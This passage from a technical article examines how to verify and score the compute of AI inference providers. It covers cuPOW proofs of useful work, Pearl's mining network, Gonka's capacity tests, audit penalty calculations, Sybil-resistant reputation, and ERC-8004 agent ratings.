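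Komargodski and Weinstein do this for the product of two matrices, A and B. In their first attempt, the prover adds a random matrix to each input, multiplies the results and hashes the product. The randomness stops the prover from choosing inputs that are easy to multiply. But recovering AB from the noisy product takes two more full multiplications, so an honest prover does three, while a cheat who doesn't want AB does one.

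Their solution is to use noise with a simple structure. A low-rank matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one, and multiplying by it takes little work because the prover can multiply by the two thin pieces in turn. The scheme, called cuPOW, works as follows for n × n matrices and noise of rank r:

1. The prover hashes the fresh challenge together with A and B, and uses the result to generate two noise matrices, E and F. It can't choose A and B to suit the noise, because changing them changes the noise.
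2. It adds the noise to get A + E and B + F.
3. It multiplies these in square blocks, r numbers on a side, and keeps a running total for each block of the result.
4. It hashes every running total. A hash below the target is a hit.
5. It removes the noise by calculating AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F).

The matrices from the earlier sumcheck example show how this works with noise of rank 1. Here E is the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 1), and F is the column (1, 1) times the row (1, 2):

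```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     E = 1 1     F = 1 2
    3 4         7 8         2 2         1 2

A + E = 2 3     B + F = 6  8     noisy product = 36  46
        5 6             8 10                     78 100
```

With r = 1, each block is a single number. The top-left entry starts as 2 × 6 = 12 and becomes 12 + 3 × 8 = 36, and the prover hashes both 12 and 36. The noise terms AF and E(B + F) add up to

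```
17 24
35 50
```

Subtracting these from the noisy product leaves 19, 22, 43 and 50, which is the correct value of AB.

For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and r = 64, the prover has 262,144 running totals to hash, and each is a separate chance of a hit. Larger multiplications give proportionally more chances.

### Why all-zero inputs no longer help

An all-zero matrix lets a provider write down a correct product without multiplying anything. In cuPOW, a provider that sets both A and B to zero still has to multiply E by F. In the small example, that product is

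```
2 4
4 8
```

The provider can get this result faster by multiplying E's row by F's column, which gives 2, and then doubling the product of E's column and F's row. For large matrices, this takes about r/n of the work of a full multiplication. If the puzzle used only the final product, a cheating provider could therefore collect hits 64 times as fast in the 4,096-wide example.

But the puzzle uses the running totals, which the shortcut skips. The top-left entry is 1 after the first step and 2 after the second, and the prover has to hash both. The prover could apply the shortcut separately at every step, but that would eliminate the saving, because there are n/r steps and each takes about r/n of the work of a full multiplication. With 4,096-wide matrices, there are 64 steps, each taking about a 64th of that work.

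### The overhead and the unproved conjecture

Making and removing the noise takes six multiplications by thin matrices if the prover reuses what it can. Each takes r/n as much arithmetic as the main multiplication, so together they add 6r/n. For r = 64, that is about 9% when n is 4,096 and under 1% when n is 40,960. Komargodski and Weinstein describe the total work as 1 + o(1) times that of the plain multiplication, meaning the extra share shrinks towards zero as the matrices grow.

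The overhead is larger on real hardware. Komargodski and Weinstein timed the scheme with 8-bit integers on five layer shapes, four from Llama 3.3 70B and one from DeepSeek-V3. It took 7.8% to 34.3% longer than NVIDIA's standard library, and the total time for the four Llama shapes was about 15% longer. The scheme was faster than the routine in vLLM, a popular serving program, on two of the five shapes.

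These tests processed 32,768 tokens together, which is much more practical for processing prompts than for generating answers. One of the steps for removing noise takes r/M as much arithmetic as the main multiplication, where M is the number of tokens in the batch. When a provider generates one token at a time for 64 customers, M is 64, and this step alone doubles the arithmetic. The scheme also works only with integers, and Komargodski and Weinstein list a floating-point version as an open problem. A provider would have to change the number format of the 16-bit model in the running example to use the scheme.

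The security rests on an unproven conjecture that no method computes all the running totals for two random low-rank matrices substantially faster than the best known general method. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025) explain why they believe it. Each small block of noise looks completely random by itself, so computing any one running total requires multiplying two random blocks. The blocks are related because they all come from the same thin matrices. To exploit those relationships, a cheat would apparently have to solve systems of linear equations, which the paper conjectures is as hard as multiplying the matrices.

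This is a reasonable argument, but the problem is new and has received much less scrutiny than standard cryptographic assumptions. The conjecture also rules out only shortcuts that improve without limit as the matrices grow. Someone could find a trick that halves the work at every size without contradicting the conjecture, and would then get double credit in a cost-weighted score.

### What Pearl's miners computed

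Pearl is a blockchain that launched on this scheme in spring 2026 and pays miners in a coin called PRL. Together AI, an AI infrastructure provider, endorsed it, saying GPUs could earn PRL while they did training and inference. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) examined the network that May and June. It estimated that mining occupied the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and drew 112 megawatts, and concluded that the mining produced no useful AI computation.

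Both numbers are converted from the network's reported speed of 24 quintillion hashes per second. They work out to 75 trillion hashes per second and 350 watts for each RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. The real number of machines could be quite different, since a faster card counts as several RTX 3090s.

The conclusion about usefulness has several kinds of evidence behind it:

- Pearl's verifier checks that the matrices contain whole numbers from −64 to 64, that they match the miner's commitment, and that the winning block is correct. It doesn't check whether they came from an AI model. Pearl's own reference miner fills them with random numbers.
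- Basu wrote a miner that used only random matrices. A mining pool, which combines many miners' work and shares the rewards, accepted 44 of its results.
- The most widely used mining program contained 4,803 text strings related to matrix multiplication and mining, and none related to common inference software.
- While mining, the graphics cards used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of memory. Basu would expect at least 16 for the weights of a language model doing comparable work.

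There is strong evidence that miners can earn PRL without doing anything useful, and that the main mining program works this way. The evidence that the whole network does no useful work is weaker. The study covered 8,012 machines in one pool with about 21% of the network's computing power, and inferred what they were running from the pool's usual software. Searching a program for text strings can also miss code that its developers have hidden. The figure of zero useful work is therefore an extrapolation, though it is probably close for ordinary miners.

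A miner without paying customers also has no financial reason to load a model. Basu estimates that running inference alongside mining would slow the mining by 10% to 30%, and the reward per hit is the same either way. The study's profit figures are less reliable. It gives the return on an RTX 3090 as −1% in one place and −72% in another, apparently because it used two different coin prices.

Filtering out random matrices would not solve the problem. Real model weights cluster around zero, so a simple statistical check can easily tell them from uniformly random numbers. But a miner can draw random numbers from a bell curve instead, with almost no computation, and the check would accept them.

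The strongest defence of Pearl is that it never claimed its protocol would enforce usefulness. The cuPOW papers state that miners choose their own matrices, and Pearl's white paper, according to Basu, describes contracts for customers' computations as future work. Together AI also uses mining revenue to discount inference. Basu replies that promoters describe the work as already useful, and that a subsidy for inference on Together AI's machines doesn't make other miners' work useful. That seems right, but the study did not measure Together AI's own machines, so it may have missed some useful mining.

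Pearl may have made useful computation more expensive. Average rental prices for low-cost GPUs on the marketplace vast.ai rose 38% after the main mining program came out in May, while prices for data-centre GPUs rose about 15%. Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl. This estimate assumes that prices for both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage. People were also mining on some data-centre GPUs, which complicates the comparison.

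### Gonka's original test

Gonka is a network of GPU owners, called hosts, who serve AI models and earn a coin called GNK. It measures each host's computing capacity in a regular timed test and uses the result to set the host's votes and rewards. This measurement is the closest thing in operation to a cost-weighted score.

Gadaev, Liberman and colleagues, in *Transformer-Based Proof-of-Work*, describe the original test. At the start, every host uses the latest state of the blockchain to generate the same transformer (the type of network behind most language models), with 5.5 billion random weights. Nobody can prepare for these weights in advance. The host then tries one number, or nonce, after another:

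1. It combines the nonce with its own public key and the shared seed to produce an input of 128 tokens.
2. It runs the transformer and takes the last output vector, scaled to length 1.
3. It shuffles the vector's entries in an order that depends on the nonce.
4. If the shuffled vector is close enough to a shared target, the nonce is a hit.

About one nonce in 900 succeeds and counts as a hit. Each nonce takes 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP by the 2NT formula, so each hit represents about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The batch in the running example takes as much computation as about 276 hits represent, and an estimate based on that many hits would typically be off by about 6%. Other hosts act as validators and rerun only the hits, so each check takes about 1/900 of the original computation.

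Shuffling is meant to stop a host from using one good nonce to find others. Gadaev and colleagues know of no successful shortcut, but they neither prove that none exists nor report experiments. A shortcut might exist if a random transformer's outputs cluster around a common direction. A host could then shuffle that direction for each nonce, which takes almost no computation, and run the transformer only when the result looked promising. Gadaev and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs are not perfectly uniform but argue that they have no structure a host could exploit.

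Rounding differences between GPUs can make an honest hit fail when a validator reruns it. The test allows for this with an expected mismatch rate, p, which might be one in 100,000. If k of a host's n hits fail, the validator calculates the probability that an honest host would have had at least k failures:

P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p).

Suppose a host submits 1,000 hits, p is one in 100,000, and validators reject any result that an honest host would get less than once in 1,000 times. (The paper doesn't set this threshold.) An honest host would have one failure about 1% of the time, so a host with one failure passes and gets credit for the other 999 hits. Two failures would happen only about once in 20,000 times, so a host with two gets no credit. A host gains nothing by adding a fake hit, even if it passes, because the validators subtract every failure from the total.

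A host's share of the votes is its number of valid hits divided by everyone's:

Wᵢ = validᵢ / Σⱼ validⱼ.

A host with 300 of the network's 12,000 valid hits would have a 2.5% share. Gonka also divides rewards in proportion to measured compute. It issues a fixed number of coins each period, initially 323,000 GNK, of which this host would receive 8,075.

### How a new test changed the weights

In February 2026, Gonka replaced the random transformer with a test on Qwen3-235B, the model its hosts were then serving. Gonka's *Announcements* (2026) give the typical weight of several GPUs immediately before and after the change:

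| GPU | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 129 | 17 | −87% |
| A100, 80 GB | 204 | 128 | −37% |
| H100, 80 GB HBM3 | 425 | 293 | −31% |
| H200 | 512 | 304 | −41% |
| B200 | 740 | 301 | −59% |

Votes and rewards depend on shares, so only the ratios between scores matter. One B200 counted as 1.74 of these H100s under the old test and 1.03 under the new one. Gonka reports that ordinary inference on the Qwen model showed the same relative differences between GPUs as the new test. The new test was therefore a better guide to how fast a host could serve that model, but it could be misleading for other models.

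The current test counts the nonces each host processes instead of looking for rare hits. According to Gonka's *Glossary*, all hosts run a model with randomly altered layers at the same time, and a host's weight depends on this count. The software checks the results by recomputing the nonces, counting the output vectors that differ by more than an allowed distance, and applying a binomial test to the number that differ, as described in Gonka's *验证 ML 节点部署*, a Chinese-language guide to testing a host's machines.

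Hosts have to do the checking themselves, and some don't. In one January test, hosts with about 36% of the previous weight submitted results but did little or none of the required checking, so many machines received no weight. In February, a regular test overlapped with a surprise one, and apparently no machine recorded a result. Hosts stopped the blockchain while developers prepared a fix.

### The current weighting rules

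Gonka now tests hosts on three models. A nonce takes more work on some models than on others, so the network multiplies a host's result on each model by a coefficient and adds up the products. Suppose a host scores 1,000 on MiniMax-M2.7, with a coefficient of 0.3024, and 500 on GLM-5.3-Flash, with a coefficient of 0.62. The network rounds each product down, so the host's combined weight is 302 + 310 = 612.

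Since October 2026, the network has been able to adjust these coefficients to steer hosts towards models in short supply. Each of the three models has a target of about a third of the network's compute. If too few hosts run a model, its coefficient normally rises by 0.5% to 5% per epoch (about 23 hours). Work above the target counts at the model's minimum coefficient. The coefficient for GLM-5.3-Flash can range from 0.558 to 1.556, so a host could eventually get 2.8 times as much credit for the same work. At 5% per epoch, this would take about three weeks. The coefficient for MiniMax-M2.7 is fixed.

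This is a sensible way to run a marketplace, but an outsider can no longer tell from the weight alone how much computation a host did.

When the network checks results for a model that a host doesn't run, the host can still support another host's votes. In Gonka's *Multi-Model PoC*, a host that does this gives about 5% of its weight to the host it supports. A host that openly refuses loses about 10%, and one that does nothing can lose about 15%.

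The regular test comes at the end of each epoch, so a host could rent extra GPUs for the test and return them afterwards. Gonka runs surprise re-tests and compares each result with the host's weight from the regular test. A host whose re-test result is 50% or less of that weight loses its whole reward for the epoch.

In October the network added challenges aimed at a single host. An approved challenger deposits its own money, equal to a fraction of the reward the host can still earn in that epoch. The host must then stop serving customers and run the test at full capacity until the next regular test. If the host passes, it receives the deposit. If it fails, the challenger gets the deposit back and the host suffers the same penalty as for a failed re-test. Gonka added these challenges because statistics on customers' requests may not reveal every gap between a host's claimed and actual capacity.

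Another October rule limits how quickly a host can gain votes. Its voting weight is

min(weight in this epoch, confirmed weight in the previous epoch).

A host whose weight grows from a confirmed 400 to 1,000 earns rewards on 1,000 immediately but votes with only 400 until the next epoch. A new host earns rewards but has no votes in its first epoch. A host that fails a re-test has a confirmed weight of zero, so it has no votes in the next epoch. The network also limits each host to 30% of the total, first for the weight that determines rewards and again for votes, although one owner could run several hosts.

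Two further rules make a host's influence depend on more than its compute. According to the June 2026 version of Gonka's *FAQ*, only 20% of a host's weight is active by default, and the host has to deposit coins to activate the rest. If it deposits half the required amount, 60% of its weight is active. The network can confiscate part of the deposit if the host returns invalid answers or fails a re-test.

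The other exception is for three "guardian" hosts that the project team runs. Gonka's *Voting Power, Genesis Guardians and Delegation* explains that the network raises their combined votes to about 25% of the total, whatever their measured compute. The boost is meant to prevent a hostile takeover while the network is small, and it ends automatically once total voting power passes 15 million. A 25% share doesn't let the guardians pass or veto a proposal by themselves, but it gives them far more influence than their compute alone would.

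### What a proof of work adds to the 1,000 requests

Pearl's proofs measure effort, and Gonka's timed tests measure capacity. Neither is good evidence that a provider did a particular customer's job.

Suppose the provider in the running example serves an integer version of the 70B model and submits cuPOW hits as evidence of its work. An honest run takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A cheating provider could answer with the 8B model, which takes 4 × 10¹⁶, and use the other 3.1 × 10¹⁷ to multiply random matrices. On average, it would find as many hits as an honest provider. It would use the same number of FLOP but could need much less machine time, because a GPU multiplies large random matrices much more efficiently than it generates tokens one by one.

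A host in Gonka could pass the timed test with the right model and then use a smaller one for a customer's request. To catch this, Gonka separately checks 1% to 10% of customers' requests, checking hosts with a good reputation less often. These checks provide the evidence about the customer's job, since the timed test only measures capacity.

The buyer should be able to tie cuPOW hits more closely to the job by supplying the challenge and accepting a hit only if its matrices came from the committed 70B weights and the recorded inputs for the buyer's own requests. A provider running the 8B model could then not produce valid hits, even by multiplying random matrices. The provider would have to commit to the inputs of every multiplication, and the buyer would have to check that the inputs behind each hit followed from its prompts, either by re-executing the inference or by verifying a proof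 that it was done correctly. No published system combines these steps. Basu suggests similar ways to establish where the matrices came from, including signed commitments from model developers and attestation by a TEE, but Pearl's verifier does not require any of them.

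## Turning cost and evidence into a score

The cost table gives the size of a claimed job, and the checks limit how much of the claim could be false. The scoring rule below combines the two. It is a derivation, not a published standard, and draws on economic models of deterrence and research into reputation systems.

Cost enters the design in three places:

- **Credit** is how much a job counts once someone has verified it. The batch of 1,000 requests is worth up to 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
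- **Saving** is what the provider keeps by cheating. Running the 8B model avoids 89% of the computation, or 3.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- **Forgery cost** is what the provider would have to spend to produce convincing evidence of work it didn't do. For a bare receipt, this is the cost of one digital signature.

A larger claim raises the credit and the saving, but a false receipt for it is no harder to produce.

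### Why a large claim is not evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours honesty. It is the probability of seeing that evidence from an honest provider divided by the probability of seeing it from a cheating one. Multiplying the odds of honesty by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a buyer thinks that one provider in 20 would cheat on a small job, which makes the odds of honesty 19 to 1. On a job where cheating saves much more, the buyer might expect one in five to cheat, which lowers the odds to 4 to 1. If the provider then claims to have run the 70B model on the larger job, the likelihood ratio is 1, because an honest provider and a cheat would both make that claim. The odds therefore stay at 4 to 1, and the buyer has more reason to doubt this claim than one about the small job.

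Clean checks do change the odds. The table assumes that honest providers always pass and that checking a bad block always exposes it.

| Evidence | Cheating it is tested against | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bare signed receipt | Any | About 1 |
| 60 clean cost-weighted draws | 1% of the cost is bad | 1.8 |
| 60 clean cost-weighted draws | 5% of the cost is bad | 22 |
| 60 clean cost-weighted draws | 20% of the cost is bad | About 650,000 |

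If the suspected cheat would fake 5% of the cost, 60 clean draws raise the odds that the provider is honest from 4 to 1 to about 87 to 1. They are only weak evidence on whether a provider fakes 1%. The receipt's likelihood ratio may be slightly above 1, since some cheats won't want to sign a false statement.

### The scoring formula

The score adds up the credit for each unique job:

score = Σⱼ Cⱼ × eⱼ × 2^(−aⱼ/h),

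where Cⱼ is the reference cost of job j, eⱼ is the share of it that the evidence supports, aⱼ is the job's age and h is the half-life of the credit.

In the running example, C is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If 60 cost-weighted draws find nothing wrong, the bad share is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence, so e is 0.951. The provider receives about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of credit on the day of the job. The credit has a half-life of 90 days, so it falls to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP after three months.

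If the provider submits only a bare receipt, e is zero and the provider earns no verified credit. The scoring page can still list 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP as claimed work, in a separate column excluded from the sum.

As in the sampling plan above, prompts and answers need separate draws, so the verifier should make 60 from each pool.

Clean draws from several batches add up, so six from each of ten equal batches also support 95% of the total cost. If each batch were judged on its own, its six draws would support only 61% of its cost.

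The formula reduces credit too little when a draw fails. One bad draw in 60 raises the upper limit on the bad share from 4.9% to 7.7%, so the credit would fall only from 95% to 92%. A provider that saves 89% of its computation would accept that reduction. A failed draw should suspend credit for the whole batch and trigger a penalty.

Other kinds of evidence are harder to turn into a share. A valid proof of the full computation with public weights supports all of it. For a hardware report, no statistical formula gives the chance that someone has extracted the chip's key, so any discount is a policy choice that the maintainer should publish with the cost table. If two methods cover the same job, the score should use the higher share, not the sum.

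The credit decays because a provider can change its owner, machines or habits, and because a provider about to leave the market may be tempted to exploit its old score. Evidence on how much history is useful is limited. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ranked sellers in a market where AI agents pay for online services, then checked which new seller each buyer chose next. The best rule ranked that seller first for 12.9% of buyers with 15 days of history, 24.7% with 30 days and 22.8% with 90 days. This suggests that about a month of history captures most of the useful information, although the study tested predictions of buyers' choices, not of sellers' honesty.

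Decay has to depend on the age of the job. If it depended on the age of the account, providers could avoid it by opening new accounts.

### How large the penalty must be

A provider that cheats keeps its saving s for certain. An auditor checks the job with probability a and detects the cheating with probability d, in which case the provider pays a penalty F. On average, cheating doesn't pay if

a × d × F ≥ s.

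Suppose an auditor checks one batch in 20 and each check catches a swap 99% of the time. A swap saves 0.89C, so the penalty must be at least 0.89C / (0.05 × 0.99), or about 18 times the cost of the batch.

The auditor can greatly reduce the required penalty by checking 5% of the requests in every batch instead. A provider that swaps the model for a whole batch faces about 50 checks and will almost certainly be caught, so the penalty only has to exceed 0.89C. A provider that cheats on a single request has a 5% chance of being caught, but it saves so little that a penalty of 0.018C is enough. A penalty equal to the cost of one batch therefore deters both, with the same amount of checking.

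The required penalty is slightly smaller if a caught provider also loses its saving. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the penalty must then be nine times the gain when the chance of detection is 10%, and 19 times when it is 5%. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same rule to a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer. If the auditor checks ten of 200 parts, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain when one part is bad, but only 1.45 times when ten are bad. Both calculations assume that someone can collect the penalty.

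Secret retries can make almost any penalty too small to deter cheating. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* considers a cheater who makes five hidden attempts and keeps one that escapes the audit. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection, all five are caught only once in 100,000 cases, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. The buyer's signed job number prevents such retries by allowing only one commitment per job.

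False alarms also raise the penalty needed to deter cheating, because a provider that might be punished anyway has less to lose by doing it. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) calculates this penalty by dividing the gain from cheating by the detection gap, the extra chance of failing an audit that cheating brings, so no penalty works if cheating doesn't raise that chance.

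If the auditor applies the single-word fingerprint test described earlier, with both error rates at 10.6%, to 5% of batches, the detection gap is 3.9% and the penalty must be about 23C. An honest provider would then lose, on average, 12% of a batch's cost on every batch it served. If both error rates were 1%, it would lose about 0.9%. A large penalty is therefore reasonable only when false alarms are very rare.

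The penalty may also be limited, for example by the provider's assets. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) includes such a cap in its model of audits. If nobody can collect more than 5C in the running example, the auditor has to check 18% of batches instead of 5%. The model also shows why auditors should commit to a public audit rate. Providers respond to the rate they expect, so a secret rate deters them less if they underestimate it.

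**Lost future income** can supply part of the penalty. In Qazi's model, a provider that fails an audit forfeits part of its deposit and drops to a tier with lower rewards. If that demotion would cost it future profits worth 10C, an immediate penalty of 8C would bring the total to the required 18C. The total penalty must be high enough in the worst conditions, such as when GPU rents double and cheating saves twice as much money.

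This only works if the provider can't return under a new name. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when new names are free, everyone has to distrust newcomers, including honest ones. Starting new providers at a score of zero has this effect.

Penalties also shrink when a network takes a fixed share of a provider's remaining deposit each time it catches the provider cheating. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) studied such networks in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. With a deposit of 100 and a share of 20%, the penalties are 20, then 16, then 12.8, while the saving from each cheat stays the same. A share just large enough to deter the first cheat is therefore too small to deter later ones. Shang and colleagues estimate that providers in three existing systems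 would earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating than by being honest, even though all three satisfy the single-round condition.

In the running example, an 18C penalty requires a deposit of about 90C if the network takes 20% of the deposit per offence. For a provider that expects to serve about 20 more batches, the correction by Shang and colleagues raises the deposit to about 107C. The network can avoid the problem by taking the whole deposit on the first offence or, as Qazi's model assumes, by making the provider top up its deposit before it works again.

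### Choosing a method when checking costs money

Let k be the cost of checking one batch and f the chance that the check wrongly fails an honest provider. The audit rate needed to deter cheating is a = s / ((d − f)F), and the average cost per batch is

a × (k + fF).

Honest providers bear the second part of this cost and will probably add it to their prices. The table compares three methods from earlier sections, using a penalty of 18C and assumed error rates of 1% for rerunning the batch and zero for the proofs. The proofs take 45 times as much computation as the job itself.

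| Method | Cost of one check | Audit rate needed | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with shared seeds | C | 5.0% | 6% of C |
| Single-word fingerprint | Almost nothing | 6.3% | 12% of C |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every answer | 45C | 4.9% | 220% of C |

The fingerprint test costs only a few cents, but its false alarms make it twice as expensive overall as rerunning the batch.

Combining the fingerprint test with a rerun is better than using either alone. The auditor runs the fingerprint test first and reruns the batch only if the provider fails. If the errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1% and the average cost to about 0.7% of C. A provider that sends short questions to the real model would pass the fingerprint test, so the auditor should also rerun some batches at random.

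*EigenAI* (2026) describes a network with two levels of checking. In light audits, a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun a request, but they can't impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a larger committee reruns it inside TEEs, and the provider loses some of its deposit if at least two thirds of the committee find a mismatch. Light audits can deter a provider only if failing one is likely to lead to a full challenge.

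Some methods add overhead to every job, whether or not anyone checks it. Recording the intermediate values for block sampling slowed a small model by 1% to 13% in the tests described earlier. The method therefore adds less overhead than occasional reruns only if the provider can keep the slowdown near the low end of that range.

*AZR* (Virani, 2026) chooses a verification method for each request. The system rates the money at stake, the ways an attacker could interfere and the sensitivity of the data, then adds the weighted ratings into a risk score. It uses zero-knowledge proofs for the riskiest requests, and TEEs or a scheme that reruns only disputed results for the others. For BERT, a small language model, Virani estimates that this costs 61% less than using zero-knowledge proofs for every request. Many of the figures are projections, and the saving depends on an assumed mix of requests.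 The buyer should set the risk rating, since a cheating provider would prefer every job to be rated low-risk.

### Splitting and merging identities

A provider can usually register several accounts, or share one with other providers. A scoring rule should give it no reason to do either. Suppose a provider has 100 units of verified work:

| Rule | One account with 100 units | 100 accounts with 1 unit each | What it rewards |
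|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| Square root | 10 | 100 | Splitting |
| Square | 10,000 | 100 | Merging |
| Linear with a cap of 30 per account | 30 | 100 | Splitting |

Square roots and caps are popular ways to stop large participants from dominating, but without a check on identity they favour whoever opens the most accounts. If two providers each have 100 units, the square-root rule gives each half the total. If one then splits its units evenly across 100 accounts, its share rises to 91%.

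*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) proves that the linear rule, which divides a fixed reward in proportion to work, is the only rule that pays out the whole amount, never charges anyone, ignores participants' names, and gives them no reason to split up or join forces. This holds for participants who care only about their average reward.

The result changes if rewards are random and participants dislike risk. Chen and colleagues showed that the only rule that then satisfies the conditions is to pay nobody, because participants will join forces to smooth their income, as Bitcoin miners do in mining pools. Dividing every reward exactly in proportion to work avoids this. A compute score would have the same problem if only the audited jobs earned credit, so it should credit all the jobs from which the sample was drawn.

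The evidence share also means the linear rule is no longer neutral between one account and many. A provider with 60 clean draws on one account gets credit for 95% of its work. If it splits into ten accounts with six draws each, it gets 61%. This discourages Sybil attacks, but it also encourages small providers to merge behind a broker, which makes it harder to tell who ran each job. The effect shrinks as draws increase, and with 600 draws in total the figures are 99.5% and 95%.

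### What the theorems on Sybil-proof reputation rule out

Chen and colleagues assume that the system can measure work. Many reputation systems have only participants' reports, and the results for these are much more discouraging. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recounts Douceur's result that, except under unrealistic assumptions, Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of dealings and gives nobody a special position, so an attacker can copy the whole pattern with fake accounts and the copies will get the same scores as the originals. Some asymmetric functions, which start from participants that whoever reads the scores already trusts, are Sybil-proof.

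Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied scores that track how much work participants have done for one another. One of their examples works like this:

1. A participant does 10 units of real work for you, so you give its reports some weight.
2. It creates a fake account and reports that this account has done 10 units of work for it.
3. The fake account's score rises, and you do some work for it in return.
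4. When the fake account has used up its score, the participant creates another.

They proved that such an attack exists for every scoring rule that ignores accounts with no dealings, treats accounts alike regardless of name, lets a single report raise a stranger's score, and never rewards a false report about one's own dealings.

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues objected that this proof omits part of the attacker's cost, namely the real work that earned the attacker its trust. Under their definitions, which include that work, the theorem no longer holds. According to the paper, Seuken and Parkes agreed. The more careful definitions also expose a weakness in max-flow scores, which limit an account's score by how much genuine trust can flow to it. No fake account can score higher than the attacker, but the attacker can create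 any number of them, and their combined score can grow without limit.

*MeritRank* (2022) tries to limit the benefit of Sybil attacks rather than eliminate it, by reducing trust as it passes from one account to the next. This makes the scores less accurate. *AgentValve* (2026), a system for authorising payments between AI agents, limits a group of fake accounts to the total capacity that honest agents have extended to the group.

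The attack works only if a report alone can raise a score, and verifying the computation prevents this. The fake account in the example would earn nothing until it had done 10 units of computation that passed the checks. But the attacker can still do that computation for a fake customer.

### Buying a reputation

A provider can open a second account, pose as a buyer and send itself 1,000 meaningless requests. It runs the 70B model honestly, so every check passes. Qazi describes self-dealing, in which providers buy or pretend to buy their own service, as common in networks that reward providers with newly issued coins.

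The main cost of this attack is computation, which is inexpensive. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and $2.50 per GPU-hour, the batch costs about 25 cents. A thousand such batches would cost about $250, perhaps a few times more at realistic speeds. With a 90-day half-life, maintaining that score would take about eight batches a day, or $2. A provider that could steal $10,000 from a trusting customer would find this worth paying.

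One good defence is to limit what a score allows, so that buyers don't trust a provider with more than it would lose by cheating, counting its deposit and the cost of rebuilding its score. The other is to give credit only for work that independent buyers paid for.

Ramji and colleagues show how to recognise such buyers from payment records. Suppose you and another buyer have both paid provider P, and the other buyer has also paid provider Q. Trust can flow from you to Q along this path, but each payment limits how much. An attacker who controls both the other buyer and Q can easily fake the payment between them, but can't fake the payment to P, because P is an honest outsider. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's score cannot exceed the amount it really paid to providers you already use, however many accounts it creates.

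They calculated the cheapest attack on 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them. To top every buyer's list, an attacker would need:

| Ranking rule | Cost of the attack | How often the top suggestion was the buyer's next new provider |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending by buyers who share one of your providers | $0.02 | 12.1% |
| Number of buyers who share one of your providers | $358 | 23.2% |
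| Best flow-based rule | $8,259 | 22.8% |

The flow-based rule is much harder to attack and almost as accurate, but it offers less protection against attackers with narrower goals. An attacker could reach the top 25 for all 813 buyers for $554, or rank first for the largest buyer for $291, which is 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The attacker's loss could be smaller than these amounts because it receives real services that it may be able to use or resell. The guarantee fails if the attacker already controls a provider that you use.

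A compute score could use this method by counting a verified job only when its buyer is connected to the reader through genuine payments. No published system does this yet. ANP2 Network's *Reputation You Can Mint for Free Is Not Reputation* adds that at least one checker should be independent of both the buyer and the provider. An independent checker is necessary but doesn't prevent self-dealing, because it would correctly confirm that a computation took place even if the computation was pointless.

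Running pointless computations to gain a score is also wasteful. Pearl's miners have shown that providers will multiply random matrices if a system pays them to. A deposit can make a score similarly expensive to fake without using any electricity, so deterring fakes is a weak reason to reward pointless work.

**Unequal hardware costs** make the same FLOP credit cheaper for some providers than for others. A provider with new chips may pay much less than average, and one with idle machines may pay only for electricity. Defenders of FLOP scoring can fairly reply that an efficient provider delivers the same service and deserves the same credit. But lower costs also make a reputation cheaper to fake, so a designer estimating the cost of forgery should use the price available to the best-equipped attacker.

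Large providers have an advantage under a linear rule, because 100 times the hardware can earn 100 times the score. Hu and Rong similarly point out that deposits may favour wealthy agents. Scoring by the square root would narrow the gap, but it needs reliable identity checks to stop providers from splitting into several identities. A simpler remedy is to show the upper limit on the bad share next to the total. Any provider with 300 clean draws has a limit of 1%, whatever its size, and a buyer with a small job may care only about that limit. The advantage is harder to remove when scores determine votes or rewards.

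### How existing agent scores compare

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It has separate registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. The feedback registry can return the average rating from a chosen set of reviewers.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its first months on three blockchains. A rating can be almost any number, so a single one can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 helps only a little. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise an average from m to a target τ is

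n(τ − m) / (100 − τ), rounded up,

where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 perfect ratings to reach 90. But most agents have few ratings, and the median agent needed just one. On the blockchain Base that cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as possible Sybils because they shared an initial funder. This is weaker evidence, since unrelated customers of one exchange or wallet service may also share a funder. The standard warns against averaging all feedback and expects others to build better scores on top of it.

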